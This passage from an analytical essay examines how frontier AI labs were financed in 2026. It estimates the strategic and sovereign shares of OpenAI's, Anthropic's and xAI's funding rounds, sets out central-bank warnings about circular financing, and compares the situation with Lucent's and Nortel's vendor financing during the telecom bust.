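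OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales, yet its investors paid more per dollar of run-rate revenue than Anthropic's did. Part of the gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales of Claude as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales. OpenAI's margin was also improving. But *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its run rate was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month before. In June, PitchBook had already judged Anthropic the much better business, scoring it 8.2 out of 10 against OpenAI's 4.8. A financial investor could justify either purchase, but the case for OpenAI depends more on future improvement. SoftBank and MGX may have expected that improvement, or they may have cared about something other than returns.

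### Who paid before the revenue came

Investor demand in November 2026 came after Anthropic had shown that it could sell its models, so it is not evidence that private investors would have funded the labs from 2023 to 2025. In January 2024 Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $87 million, according to the investment site inter.capital. It reached $4 billion in July 2025 and passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Google's and Amazon's reported investments in 2023 and 2024 came to about $10.6 billion, or about 120 times the January 2024 run rate. By comparison, the public offering and the suppliers' purchase together raised about one and a half times the October 2026 run rate.

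Anthropic's accounts make the early money look even more important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so much of the $126.8 billion that PitchBook had counted as deployed was probably unspent. Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of its investors' money in total, roughly as much as Google and Amazon had put in by the end of 2024.

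That is partly a coincidence, since money from all investors goes into the same account. But it suggests that the money that kept Anthropic going was small, came early and could have come largely from companies that sold it computing power. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had not yet spent most of the vast sums that financial investors had put in that year, although the money presumably helped it sign its long contracts. We can only guess whether venture funds would have supplied $10 billion to a company with so little revenue. They might have done so more slowly, in which case Anthropic might have trained fewer or smaller models.

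### Whether strategic backers made the shares safer

Financial investors may also have paid because they expected strategic backers to step in if a lab got into trouble. Suppose a lab will be worth $150 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If a rich supplier's support raises its chance of success from 60% to 80%, its expected value rises from $90 billion to $120 billion. A financial investor would then buy at a valuation of $100 billion only if the supplier supports the lab.

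Anthropic's order book doesn't show whether return-seeking investors would have paid without the suppliers, because they could read about the suppliers' $26 billion purchase before the sale closed. Anthropic's cash is better evidence, since a company with $131 billion in hand would survive if a supplier declined to buy more shares. It would be in trouble if the supplier stopped delivering chips, but a supplier that wants to sell chips has a reason to deliver them whether or not it owns shares. The expectation of further support probably matters more for OpenAI, which loses almost $11 billion a quarter.

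Paying the same price also doesn't prove that investors have the same motives. A chipmaker that would pay $120 for a share pays only $83 if that is the offer price. Some financial investors have mixed motives too, since large asset managers often own shares in Nvidia and Microsoft, which benefit from the labs' spending. None of this refutes the view, which requires only that enough investors would pay for the return, but motives would start to matter if the expected return fell.

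Large gains on paper also don't show that the labs have been good investments. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its quarterly report, which *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes. That increase reflected the price other investors had paid in new funding rounds, and MGX's gain depends on the first day's closing price. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of the $93.5 billion offering. Early prices can also fall. By mid-November, SpaceX's shares had dropped more than 7% below their June opening price, according to Pereira, though they were still slightly above the offer price.

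### Evidence that would separate the views

The banks' records of Anthropic's order book would help most in the short run. They usually list the amount each investor asked for and any limit on the price it would pay. An analyst could use them to check whether orders from investors other than the suppliers and state funds covered $119.5 billion at $83 a share. Padded orders would still be a problem, and banks rarely publish these records.

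It would be more informative to look at a round that a strategic investor left for reasons unrelated to the lab, such as a court order or a cash shortage at home. If financial investors took its place at about the same price, they would probably have paid anyway. If they took its place only at a much lower price, the strategic investor had been making the lab's capital cheaper. If the lab had to cut its computing plans, the strategic money had been speeding the lab up.

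OpenAI's November round fell short of its target, but there were no reports that a strategic investor had withdrawn, so it is not such a case. Amazon might withhold its conditional $35 billion if OpenAI neither goes public nor reaches the agreed milestone. But financial investors would then also have reason to stay away, and it would be hard to tell which loss had hurt OpenAI more. Pereira reports that observers expect OpenAI to list early in 2027. A listing would show whether public investors also want shares in a lab that spends more than twice what it earns.

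## The view that strategic money fails first and deepens a bust

If AI demand falls, a chipmaker with a stake in a lab loses sales, its stake loses value, and it has less cash to invest. On this view, suppliers would stop funding the labs sooner than a pension fund would. Because the same few suppliers back several labs, the labs could lose their funding at about the same time. Strategic investment would then speed up the race during the boom and help end it abruptly afterwards.

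### Why the losses come together

A strategic investor may find a lab worth funding but lack the money to fund it. Suppose a supplier's operations bring in $100 billion a year, $40 billion of it from AI customers. It has committed $60 billion to factories, leases and purchases, which leaves $40 billion to invest. If its AI income halves, it takes in $80 billion and still owes the $60 billion, which leaves $20 billion. If it must also pay $15 billion on guarantees it gave for its customers' debts, it has $5 billion left. Together, the 20% fall in income and the guarantee payments have cut what it can invest by almost 90%.

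The guarantees make this worse because the supplier has to pay out on them only in bad years. It could borrow to fill the gap, but its lenders would see the same drop in income.

A pension fund with a small part of its assets in AI would also lose on its stake, but workers' contributions would keep coming in. It could go on buying a lab's shares if they became cheap enough, though it is less certain that it would. Many financial investors own a lot of technology stocks, and venture funds find it hard to raise money after a crash. The view is right only if suppliers are hit harder than financial investors. That is plausible for a chipmaker that sells mostly to AI companies, but less so for Microsoft or Amazon, which have other large businesses.

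Circular financing can also make a funding cut larger. Say a lab loses $10 billion of funding and orders $6 billion fewer chips. If the supplier invests 35 cents less in the lab for each dollar of lost sales, the lab loses another $2.1 billion, orders fewer chips again, and so on. The total loss comes to about $12.7 billion, which isn't much more than the original cut. But a supplier that can't reduce its own costs may have to cut a dollar of investment for each dollar of lost sales. Each round of cuts is then 60% as large as the last, and the total loss is $25 billion. The damage depends heavily on how much suppliers have already promised to spend.

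### What central banks found

In its Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examined those promises at Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun. They had at least $2 trillion more in take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it, and residual value guarantees, which require a company to make up the difference if equipment is later worth less than an agreed amount.

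These sums are much larger than the companies' recorded debt, which Fed governor Michael Barr expected to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. But the Fed warned against comparing the two directly, partly because it did not discount future payments. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to the total, though at 6% interest the payments are worth only about $9.7 billion today. Barr also called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum", and a company may never have to pay anything on a guarantee. A lease also gives the company the use of a building, which is valuable as long as customers want the computing inside.

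The Fed's account of circular financing, summarized in 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), is the part of its report most relevant to the fragility view. Chip designers often guarantee the later value of the chips that secure their customers' loans. They and the hyperscalers also often buy shares in those customers. The Fed concluded that a downturn might therefore cost these companies far more than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. Barr added that the commitments had grown faster than recorded debt and could magnify losses (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026).

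The Fed also saw strength in the hyperscalers' cash flow, which had limited their need to borrow, at least until 2026. John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, similarly said in The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) that he was "not as worried" about the borrowing because companies with high earnings were doing it. This is a good reason to expect the largest companies to survive a slump, but a company can protect itself by cutting off the labs it funds.

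Other institutions have raised parts of the same concern. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much real demand AI companies have. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), the Bank of England's financial policy committee asked in April for more work on AI risks and thought that weaknesses in private credit, meaning loans from funds instead of banks, were getting worse. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has called the hyperscalers' hidden obligations "shadow borrowing". In one example from Huxiu's *消失”的万亿债务* (2026), Meta's Hyperion data center project borrowed $27.3 billion, but Meta recorded only an investment of $2.37 billion.

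Central banks mainly want to know whether losses would spread through the financial system. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI financing, but EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) shows that this includes big technology firms and utilities, most of which would presumably repay their loans even in a slump. People in the industry told Huxiu that a banking crisis was unlikely. They may well be right, but a lab could lose its funding without any bank being in financial trouble.

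### Lucent, Nortel and the networks they financed

The best-known case of suppliers funding a boom and then abandoning it comes from telecommunications. In the late 1990s, new American phone and internet companies, few of them profitable, were building networks to compete with the old monopolies. The equipment maker Lucent and its Canadian rival Nortel lent many of them the money to buy equipment. By September 2000 Lucent had promised its customers up to $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual sales, though they had drawn on much less. Nortel committed about $3 billion.

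Winstar, which offered businesses wireless broadband from rooftop antennas, was one of Lucent's largest borrowers. Lucent agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases and renewed the arrangement in May 2000, two months after technology stocks had peaked. Lucent's sales then weakened. In the spring of 2001 it refused Winstar another advance, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy within weeks, owing Lucent roughly $700 million. A bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it didn't need so that Lucent could meet its sales targets. The court ordered Lucent to return $188 million that Winstar had repaid shortly before the collapse.

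Dozens of other young carriers failed in the same period. Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad customer debts in its 2001 and 2002 financial years, a small part of its total losses of about $28 billion. Nortel lost $27.3 billion in 2001 alone, mostly because it wrote down companies it had bought at boom prices. Its annual sales fell from about $30 billion to less than $11 billion in two years. Losing orders hurt both companies more than the loans did. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

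The networks mostly survived after their owners failed. The phone company IDT bought Winstar's main business for about $43 million. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea fiber-optic cables, listed $22 billion of assets when it went bankrupt in January 2002. A company owned by the Singapore state bought 61.5% of it for $250 million in 2003. Much of the fiber laid in the boom had never carried traffic, and it helped make internet capacity very cheap for years.

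An AI bust would probably leave less behind than the fiber bust did, because chips don't last for decades as fiber does. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and the building and power supply for the rest. Lenders seem to expect the equipment to lose value quickly, since the loans compared in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) run for less than five years. Still, for a few years a surviving lab could rent or buy a lot of computing power at a fraction of its original cost. The most capable models could therefore keep improving even if spending collapsed, so a bust might not slow the race.

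### How today's suppliers compare

Today's suppliers are much richer than Lucent, whose operations generated little cash even in its best years. But they have less cash to spare than they used to. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the cash from their operations for the first time.

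These five companies have already freed up cash by buying back fewer of their own shares. Huxiu found that their buybacks fell from $48 billion in the last quarter of 2021 to $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. So if their income fell now, they would have to borrow more or invest less almost at once.

Their recorded debt is modest by comparison. The Fed's seven companies have $800 billion of it, roughly what the five spend on new capacity in a year. Oracle looks weaker than the others. By August the price of insurance against an Oracle default had reached its highest level since 2008, although the market professionals Huxiu consulted saw this as an adjustment to the company's new business model rather than a sign of distress.

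The customers are also stronger this time, at least at the top. Winstar never earned anything close to Anthropic's $81 billion run-rate revenue in October 2026. Anthropic has signed $530 billion of data center leases, about six and a half years of that revenue, but The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reports an analysis suggesting that each server it starts up sooner could be extremely profitable. OpenAI, with its heavy losses, is a weaker customer. Suppliers also now depend on very few customers. Lucent could lose Winstar and still have other buyers, whereas OpenAI's failure would leave data centers empty in many places at once.

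The closest counterparts to the young phone companies are the neoclouds. In October 2026, bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, yielded about 15%, roughly 10 percentage points more than US government bonds. Investors usually treat such a gap as a sign of distress. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Adding It Up* that CoreWeave could still borrow against its customers' contracts, but many investors thought it could no longer sell unsecured bonds. Demand for AI was still growing fast at the time.

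### Whether suppliers would step in instead

A cash-rich chip supplier might support its customers when others leave, contrary to the fragility view. It can afford to because it sells chips for much more than they cost to make. Under CoreWeave's loan agreements, lenders lend at most 90 cents per dollar against a contract with a customer with a strong credit rating, and at most 75 cents for other customers, including the frontier labs. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Nvidia would give up about a third of its margin if it covered the remaining 25 cents itself.

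That figure implies that a dollar's worth of chips costs Nvidia about 25 cents to make. Nvidia would receive 75 cents from the lender and spend 25 on production, so it would be 50 cents ahead even if the customer never paid the rest. Lucent kept less than half of each dollar of sales after production costs, so it had much less room to do this.

A supplier's room to help its customers shrinks in a slump, however. If lenders put up only 50 cents per dollar of sales and lower chip prices raised the production cost to 40 cents, the supplier would keep 10 cents. If lenders put up less than the production cost, the supplier would lose cash on each sale. Lenders may already be more cautious than suppliers would like. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reports that banks and investors think Nvidia's chips are worth less as security than Nvidia does. A chipmaker's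 help also doesn't pay for buildings, electricity or staff, so a lab would still need someone else's money.

Hyperscalers could also buy a failing lab outright. That would keep its researchers and chips at work, but it could leave fewer competitors. Such a rescue might therefore shorten the race, even though the buyer spent a lot of money.

The evidence so far is mixed. By December 2026, some companies could borrow for AI hardware at 7% or 8% because Meta or SpaceX backed the loan, while the power and data center developer Fermi paid up to 16.9% on loans secured by its equipment. Other projects were still waiting, including one that needed the final terms of Nvidia's promise to pay for unsold capacity. Lenders seem to follow the strongest suppliers, so a supplier can keep a project going by promising support, or stop it by withdrawing that promise.

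The rescue account would gain support if suppliers bought more shares in customers whose bonds were falling, or gave them better terms, and kept doing so after the suppliers' own revenue had dropped. The fragility view would gain support if suppliers let conditional investments lapse, sold their stakes, or cut off several labs at once while pension funds and asset managers were still buying. The timing matters because a supplier's early support may not last. Lucent renewed Winstar's credit after the stock market had turned, so an observer in the summer of 2000 would have seen it supporting its customer, but it stopped lending once its own sales had weakened.

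## How much of the frontier labs' funding is strategic or sovereign

How much a lab would suffer if suppliers and state funds stopped investing depends partly on how much of its money comes from them. Most of OpenAI's does. Suppliers and SoftBank provided about 90% of its $122 billion round in March 2026, with suppliers alone providing about 66%. Anthropic has relied more on financial investors, and strategic and sovereign investors probably supplied between 30% and 50% of its private funding. xAI has disclosed very little, but at least 15% of its last private round came from a Saudi state company.

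### Sorting the investors

The share is the money a lab raised from strategic and sovereign investors, divided by the money it raised from all investors. Both sums must cover the same period, and both must count either money promised or money paid, not a mix of the two.

Each investor should go into only one group, so that no money is counted twice. Companies that sell to a lab or resell its models go into the strategic group. Amazon and Nvidia clearly belong there, because when OpenAI took their money, it also agreed to use 2 gigawatts of computing on Amazon's chips, according to Amazon, and 5 gigawatts on Nvidia's, according to OpenAI. (The industry measures data centers by the power they draw.) State-owned funds go into the sovereign group whatever their motive, because ownership is much easier to observe. Everyone else counts as financial. SoftBank is hard to place, so it makes sense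 to calculate the share with and without it.

Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Some investors that look purely financial may not be. The asset manager Blackstone bought shares in the 2026 rounds of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Augment Pulse's *Anthropic's S-1 Reconstructed from the Record* reports that Blackstone was also helping to arrange about $36 billion of debt to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Blackstone presumably earns something from that business, which is an outside benefit in the strict sense. The bank JPMorgan Chase invested in Anthropic partly through its "Security and Resiliency Initiative", a name that suggests aims besides profit. The University of California's investment office, which bought OpenAI shares, belongs to an American state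 but behaves like any other pension investor. Counting all three as financial may slightly understate the strategic share.

### OpenAI's $122 billion round

Bloomberg reported that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. Their combined $110 billion is 90% of the round. If SoftBank counts as a financial investor, the strategic share is $80 billion, or 66%.

The other $12 billion included money from Microsoft, MGX and Temasek, a Singapore state investor, but none of them disclosed an amount. Individuals supplied more than $3 billion, so the remaining institutions supplied at most $9 billion. If a third of that came from these three, the strategic and sovereign share of the round rises from 90% to 93%. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) puts the institutions' part at $7 billion, which leaves about $2 billion of the round unexplained.

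Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes two separate agreements to buy OpenAI shares. The first required Amazon to pay $15 billion on March 31. The second let it buy another $35 billion of shares at any time, and required it to do so once OpenAI reached certain milestones or listed in the United States, whichever came first. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028. Amazon did not publish the milestones, but The Information reported that one might be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that functions at a human level.

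Amazon had paid all $50 billion of its investment in OpenAI by July 31, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, Amazon invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain the payments, so either OpenAI had reached a milestone or Amazon chose to pay early.

An early payment would not prove that Amazon was putting strategy before returns. Its agreement let it buy at the March price, and by November investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion. If the shares had already risen by July, a financial investor with the same right would have used it too. The payment also means Amazon can no longer withhold the $35 billion, so its decision can't be used to test the competing views.

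Nvidia and SoftBank were to pay in three instalments of $10 billion, at the closing, on July 1 and on October 1. The table assumes that they paid on time and that the smaller investors paid everything at the closing. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Paid by | Amazon | Nvidia | SoftBank | Others | Total | Strategic share | Share if SoftBank is financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 47 | 74% | 53% |
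| June 30 | 28.7 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 60.7 | 80% | 64% |
| July 31 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 102 | 88% | 69% |
| October 1 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 12 | 122 | 90% | 66% |

As of April, financial investors had supplied a quarter of the cash, or nearly half if SoftBank is counted as one of them. If every investor paid on schedule, all the promised money had been paid by October.

OpenAI had raised another $15 billion by November 12. If all of that came from financial investors, the strategic and sovereign share of its 2026 funding would fall to 80% ($110 billion of $137 billion). The actual share must be higher, because the buyers included SoftBank and MGX.

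### Anthropic's rounds

Anthropic's announcements list the investors but give few amounts. Its $65 billion round in May 2026 included $15 billion from hyperscalers, so at least 23% was strategic. Anthropic also named 31 other investors, six of which were strategic or sovereign: the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, and the state-owned investors GIC, MGX and Temasek. If the 31 split the remaining $50 billion equally, those six put in about $9.7 billion, which would bring the strategic and sovereign share of the round to 38%.

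The order of the list suggests a ceiling on how much the six investors paid. Lead investors usually pay at least as much as co-leads, who usually pay at least as much as the rest. Of the six, only GIC was a co-lead. The six would therefore have paid the most if they, the four leads and the other five co-leads all paid the same amount, and the remaining 16 investors paid almost nothing. Each of the six would then have paid $3.3 billion, for a total of $20 billion, and the share would be 54%. The chipmakers might have paid more than this estimate allows, since Anthropic listed them separately.

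The strategic and sovereign share of the $30 billion round in February is harder to estimate. GIC led the round with the investment firm Coatue, and MGX, QIA and Temasek took part. Anthropic also included "a portion" of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced in November 2025, when Microsoft promised up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. If the two companies put in $3 billion and the four state funds put in another $3 billion, the share was 20%. If the companies put in $10 billion and the funds $8 billion, it was 60%. These amounts are guesses, but they show how little can be inferred from the list of investors. Counting only the two companies' money, the range is 10% to 33%.

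The total for Anthropic's whole history is more reliable, because the two largest strategic investors have disclosed what they paid. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon had invested about $18 billion before the November listing and Google about $23 billion. Together, that is 29% of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz found in Anthropic's filing. The share rises only to 31% or 32% with two other totals, $126.8 billion from PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) and about $133 billion from InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, which cites Forge, a marketplace for private shares.

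If Microsoft and Nvidia had paid everything they promised in November 2025, the share would rise to 40%. Another $15 billion from the state funds and memory makers would bring it to 50%. The $15 billion is a guess, and the real amount could well be smaller.

Ownership is another measure. It reflects who took the risk when the company was small, but it is a poor measure of who supplied the cash. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Converting all of Amazon's remaining notes into shares would raise its stake to 23.6% and the two companies' combined stake to about 36%. Amazon owns so much partly because it invested early. Its notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At the lower price, a dollar bought about 40 times as many shares as in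 the public offering at $83.

### xAI's $20 billion round

xAI gave no amounts when it announced its round in January 2026. It named Nvidia and the network equipment maker Cisco as strategic investors. The others included QIA, MGX, the asset manager Fidelity and the investment firms Valor, StepStone and Baron. PIF's AI company Humain said in February that it had invested $3 billion, or 15% of the round. If the eight named investors split the other $17 billion equally, half of it was strategic or sovereign, and the total share was about 58%. Unnamed investors also took part, so equal cheques are a cruder assumption here than for Anthropic.

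The figure quickly became outdated. SpaceX took over xAI in February and raised $75 billion in its own public offering in June, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. SpaceX can spend that money on rockets, satellites or AI. If a third went to AI, Humain's known $3 billion would fall from 15% of the total to less than 7%.

The table compares the estimates. The middle column includes only amounts that investors or labs have disclosed, or that the press has attributed to a named investor.

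| Funding | Total, $ billion | Known strategic or sovereign share | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 | 90% (66% if SoftBank is financial) | 90–93% (66–68%) |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 30 | No amounts | 20–60% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | 23% | 23–54% |
| Anthropic, all private funding | 141 | 29% | 29–50% |
| Anthropic, public offering and suppliers' purchase | 117.5 | 22% | 22% or more |
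| xAI, January 2026 | 20 | 15% | 15–60% |

### What the totals miss or count twice

An announced intention may never become an investment. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's part of the March round was $30 billion. Adding the two announcements would put Nvidia's funding of OpenAI at $130 billion, more than four times what it had committed in the round.

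The same promise can also be counted twice. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic when, in April 2026, it promised $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. The May round included $5 billion that Amazon had already committed. Adding up the announcements therefore gives $38 billion, although Amazon had invested or promised only $33 billion. *Anthropic IPO Preview* found that $15 billion of this was still outstanding at the end of July, which means Amazon had paid $18 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives the same figure, taken from Amazon's quarterly report.

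It is harder to tell how much of Google's promised funding is still unpaid. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Google's contract lets it tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue. If all of that was still unpaid, adding it and Amazon's $15 billion to both the two companies' funding and Anthropic's total raises their share from 29% to 46%. But the $23 billion Google had paid by November may include some of the $30 billion, which would then be counted twice.

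Some of the support is not cash. Cloud providers have bought shares partly with computing, whose value depends on whether it is counted at list price or at the provider's cost. The chip designer Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent on chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. At that rate, a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.56.

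The agreement rules out cash payments to Anthropic, so the notes probably don't count toward the $141 billion. Like an investment, though, they let Anthropic use chips it has not paid for. Broadcom's commitment is slightly larger than everything Amazon and Google had invested before the listing. Counting all of it as strategic funding would raise the known share from 29% to 45%, but would exaggerate Broadcom's current role, since Anthropic draws on the notes only as the rent falls due.

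The $36 billion of debt for Google's chips has the opposite effect, because the lenders mainly want to be repaid. Counting it as financial money would lower Amazon and Google's share to 23%. Whether such leases are included therefore affects that share more than any disagreement over Anthropic's total.

Guarantees are even harder to count. Suppose a supplier guarantees a $10 billion loan that has a 10% chance of default, and lenders would recover half the loan in a default. The guarantee costs the supplier $0.5 billion on average. But if nobody would have made the loan without it, the guarantee brought the borrower $10 billion. Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees is almost four times its investment in OpenAI's March round, so counting even a modest fraction of that amount would change how important Nvidia appears, though only part of the benefit reaches any particular lab.

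Secondary sales, in which an investor buys shares from an existing holder, also distort estimates of strategic and sovereign funding, because the lab receives none of the money. The $2 billion that existing shareholders took from Anthropic's public offering is small, but a state fund could buy every share in a sale of employees' shares without providing any funding to the lab.

State money can also arrive through private funds. If a venture fund got a fifth of its capital from Gulf states and put $5 billion into a lab, $1 billion of that came from governments. Funds seldom name their own investors, so estimates of the sovereign share could be too low for every lab. Counting all of MGX's investments as sovereign has the opposite effect, because MGX also manages some private investors' money. Who decides how the money is invested may matter more than who originally owned it, because a state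 that invests through a venture fund normally can't make the fund buy more of a lab's shares in a downturn.

Funding totals also leave out what the labs pay back to their investors. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion for computing between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion through April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing. Google's whole investment, including the $10 billion of shares it bought with the listing, covers about two years of these payments. The payments shouldn't be subtracted from the funding totals, because Anthropic gets computing in return. But for a lab deciding how much it can spend next year, $10 billion from a pension fund may be worth more than $10 billion from a company it already owes large sums, because it can spend the pension fund's money with any supplier.

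An investor's money can also reach a supplier or rival indirectly. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI, so some of the money Amazon and the venture funds gave Anthropic helps pay for SpaceX's data centers. Amazon still wouldn't be listed as a backer of xAI.

### Revenue, debt and public listings

Customers now pay a large part of the labs' costs, which makes investors of every kind less important. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue covered about 48% of its $20.9 billion in operating costs. If investors covered the rest in the same proportions as in the March round, suppliers and SoftBank together paid for about 47% of operating costs, and suppliers alone for about 34%. These estimates are rough because operating costs include pay in shares, which uses no cash, and spread the cost of equipment over several years.

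Anthropic's customers covered about 97% of its operating costs in the same quarter. By this measure its strategic investors paid for almost nothing.

Some revenue depends on the investors. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Most of that is other companies' money and doesn't belong in the strategic share. But Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic also counts the three as customers. PitchBook warned that it would lower its rating of Anthropic's revenue if it found that existing customers' spending grew much more slowly without Google and Amazon.

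Bank debt usually lowers the strategic share. OpenAI had an undrawn credit line of about $4.7 billion at the time of the March round. Counting all of it as financial funding would lower the share from 90% to 87%. The effect is bigger when a lab borrows heavily against its own revenue. If the lenders require a supplier's guarantee, the debt is no longer evidence that the lab could do without the supplier.

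Anthropic received about $91.5 billion from its public offering, excluding the proceeds that went to existing shareholders. Suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares privately, including $20 billion from Google and Nvidia. Adding both sums to the $141 billion lowers the known strategic share from 29% to 26%. The 26% doesn't count shares bought in the offering by MGX or any other state funds.

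After a listing, the strategic share of a lab's ownership can change without any change in its funding. A strategic partner's non-voting Anthropic shares generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated investor. Amazon could sell its whole stake to pension funds, and the strategic share of Anthropic's ownership would fall sharply, but Anthropic would neither gain nor lose any money. It would lose only the prospect of further investment from Amazon, if Amazon no longer cared how Anthropic did.

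### When a small backer matters more than a large one

A lab that raises much of its money from strategic investors might lose very little if they left. Suppose two labs each want to sell $100 billion of shares at a given price. The first takes $60 billion from suppliers, although financial investors would have bought all $100 billion. The second takes $10 billion from a supplier because financial investors will buy only $90 billion. Without the suppliers, the first lab would still raise the full $100 billion, while the second would be $10 billion short.

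The supplier in the second case is the marginal funder, whose money determines how much the lab can do. Losing that supplier can reduce the lab's funding by more than the supplier would have invested. If banks had agreed to lend two dollars for each dollar of equity, a lab that lost $10 billion of equity would also lose $20 billion of loans. The lab might instead cut its share price to attract more financial investors. Existing owners would then bear part of the loss, and the lab's plans would change less.

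Google and Amazon had put about $10.6 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. That was less than 8% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October 2026, but it came before Anthropic had much revenue to show other investors. Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI was nearly five times as large, but OpenAI already had large sales and could presumably have replaced at least part of it, perhaps by selling shares at a lower price.

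OpenAI's unfinished November round is a more promising place to look for marginal funders, because it was still well short of its target after SoftBank and MGX had invested. MGX supplied at most a few percent of the March round. But if financial investors were unwilling to take MGX's place in November, MGX mattered more to what OpenAI could spend next than its share of the year's funding suggests.

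## How cloud providers buy stakes in AI labs with computing power

When a cloud provider invests in a lab, much of the money can come back to it as payment for computing. The provider ends up with a large customer and shares in the lab. Whether it overpaid for the shares depends partly on its cost of supplying the computing, which varies with how busy its data centers are.

### From investment to revenue

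Suppose a provider buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab agrees to buy $10 billion of computing power from it over two years. The provider's cash falls by $10 billion, but it records no expense because it now owns shares that cost that amount. As the lab uses the computing power, the provider gets the $10 billion back and books it as revenue. If the computing power costs $7 billion to supply, the provider also reports $3 billion of operating profit. After two years, it has $7 billion less cash than it started with, and it owns the shares.

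The provider reports a gain on its shares in the lab if the lab does well and a loss if it fails. These gains and losses usually appear under "other income", separate from the cloud business's results. An analyst who looks only at the cloud division sees the lab's payments but not the investment that helped fund them.

The revenue is real in the sense that the provider did supply the computing. American accounting rules also generally require a seller that pays a customer more for something than it is worth to subtract the excess from revenue. If the shares in the example are worth only $8 billion, the provider should report $8 billion of revenue. But a private lab's shares have no market price, so an overpayment is hard to prove, especially when the provider bought much of the funding round.

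How freely a lab can spend an investment depends on the form the investment takes. Cloud credits only buy computing from the provider that issued them. A lab that receives cash tied to a spending commitment can use it to pay staff this year, but must later spend a fixed amount with the provider. Without that commitment, the lab can spend the cash with a rival provider. FTC staff found that the labs they studied had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud, which makes that money almost as restricted as credits.

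Credits can also inflate a lab's apparent valuation. If a lab exchanges $10 billion of shares for credits, but could have bought the same computing elsewhere for $7 billion, it has in effect sold the shares at a 30% discount.

### What $10 billion of computing costs the provider

Suppose the provider pays for its shares entirely in credits worth $10 billion at list price. If the installed chips would otherwise sit idle, the extra cost is perhaps $4 billion, mostly for electricity, maintenance and wear. If another customer would have paid full price for the same capacity, the provider gives up close to $10 billion.

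The provider's outside benefit is the $6 billion difference between the list price and the running cost. Its additionality is the share of the capacity that would otherwise have stood idle. If all of the capacity would have stood idle, the deal pays off when the shares are worth at least $4 billion. The threshold rises to $7 billion if half would have stood idle, and to $10 billion if none would have.

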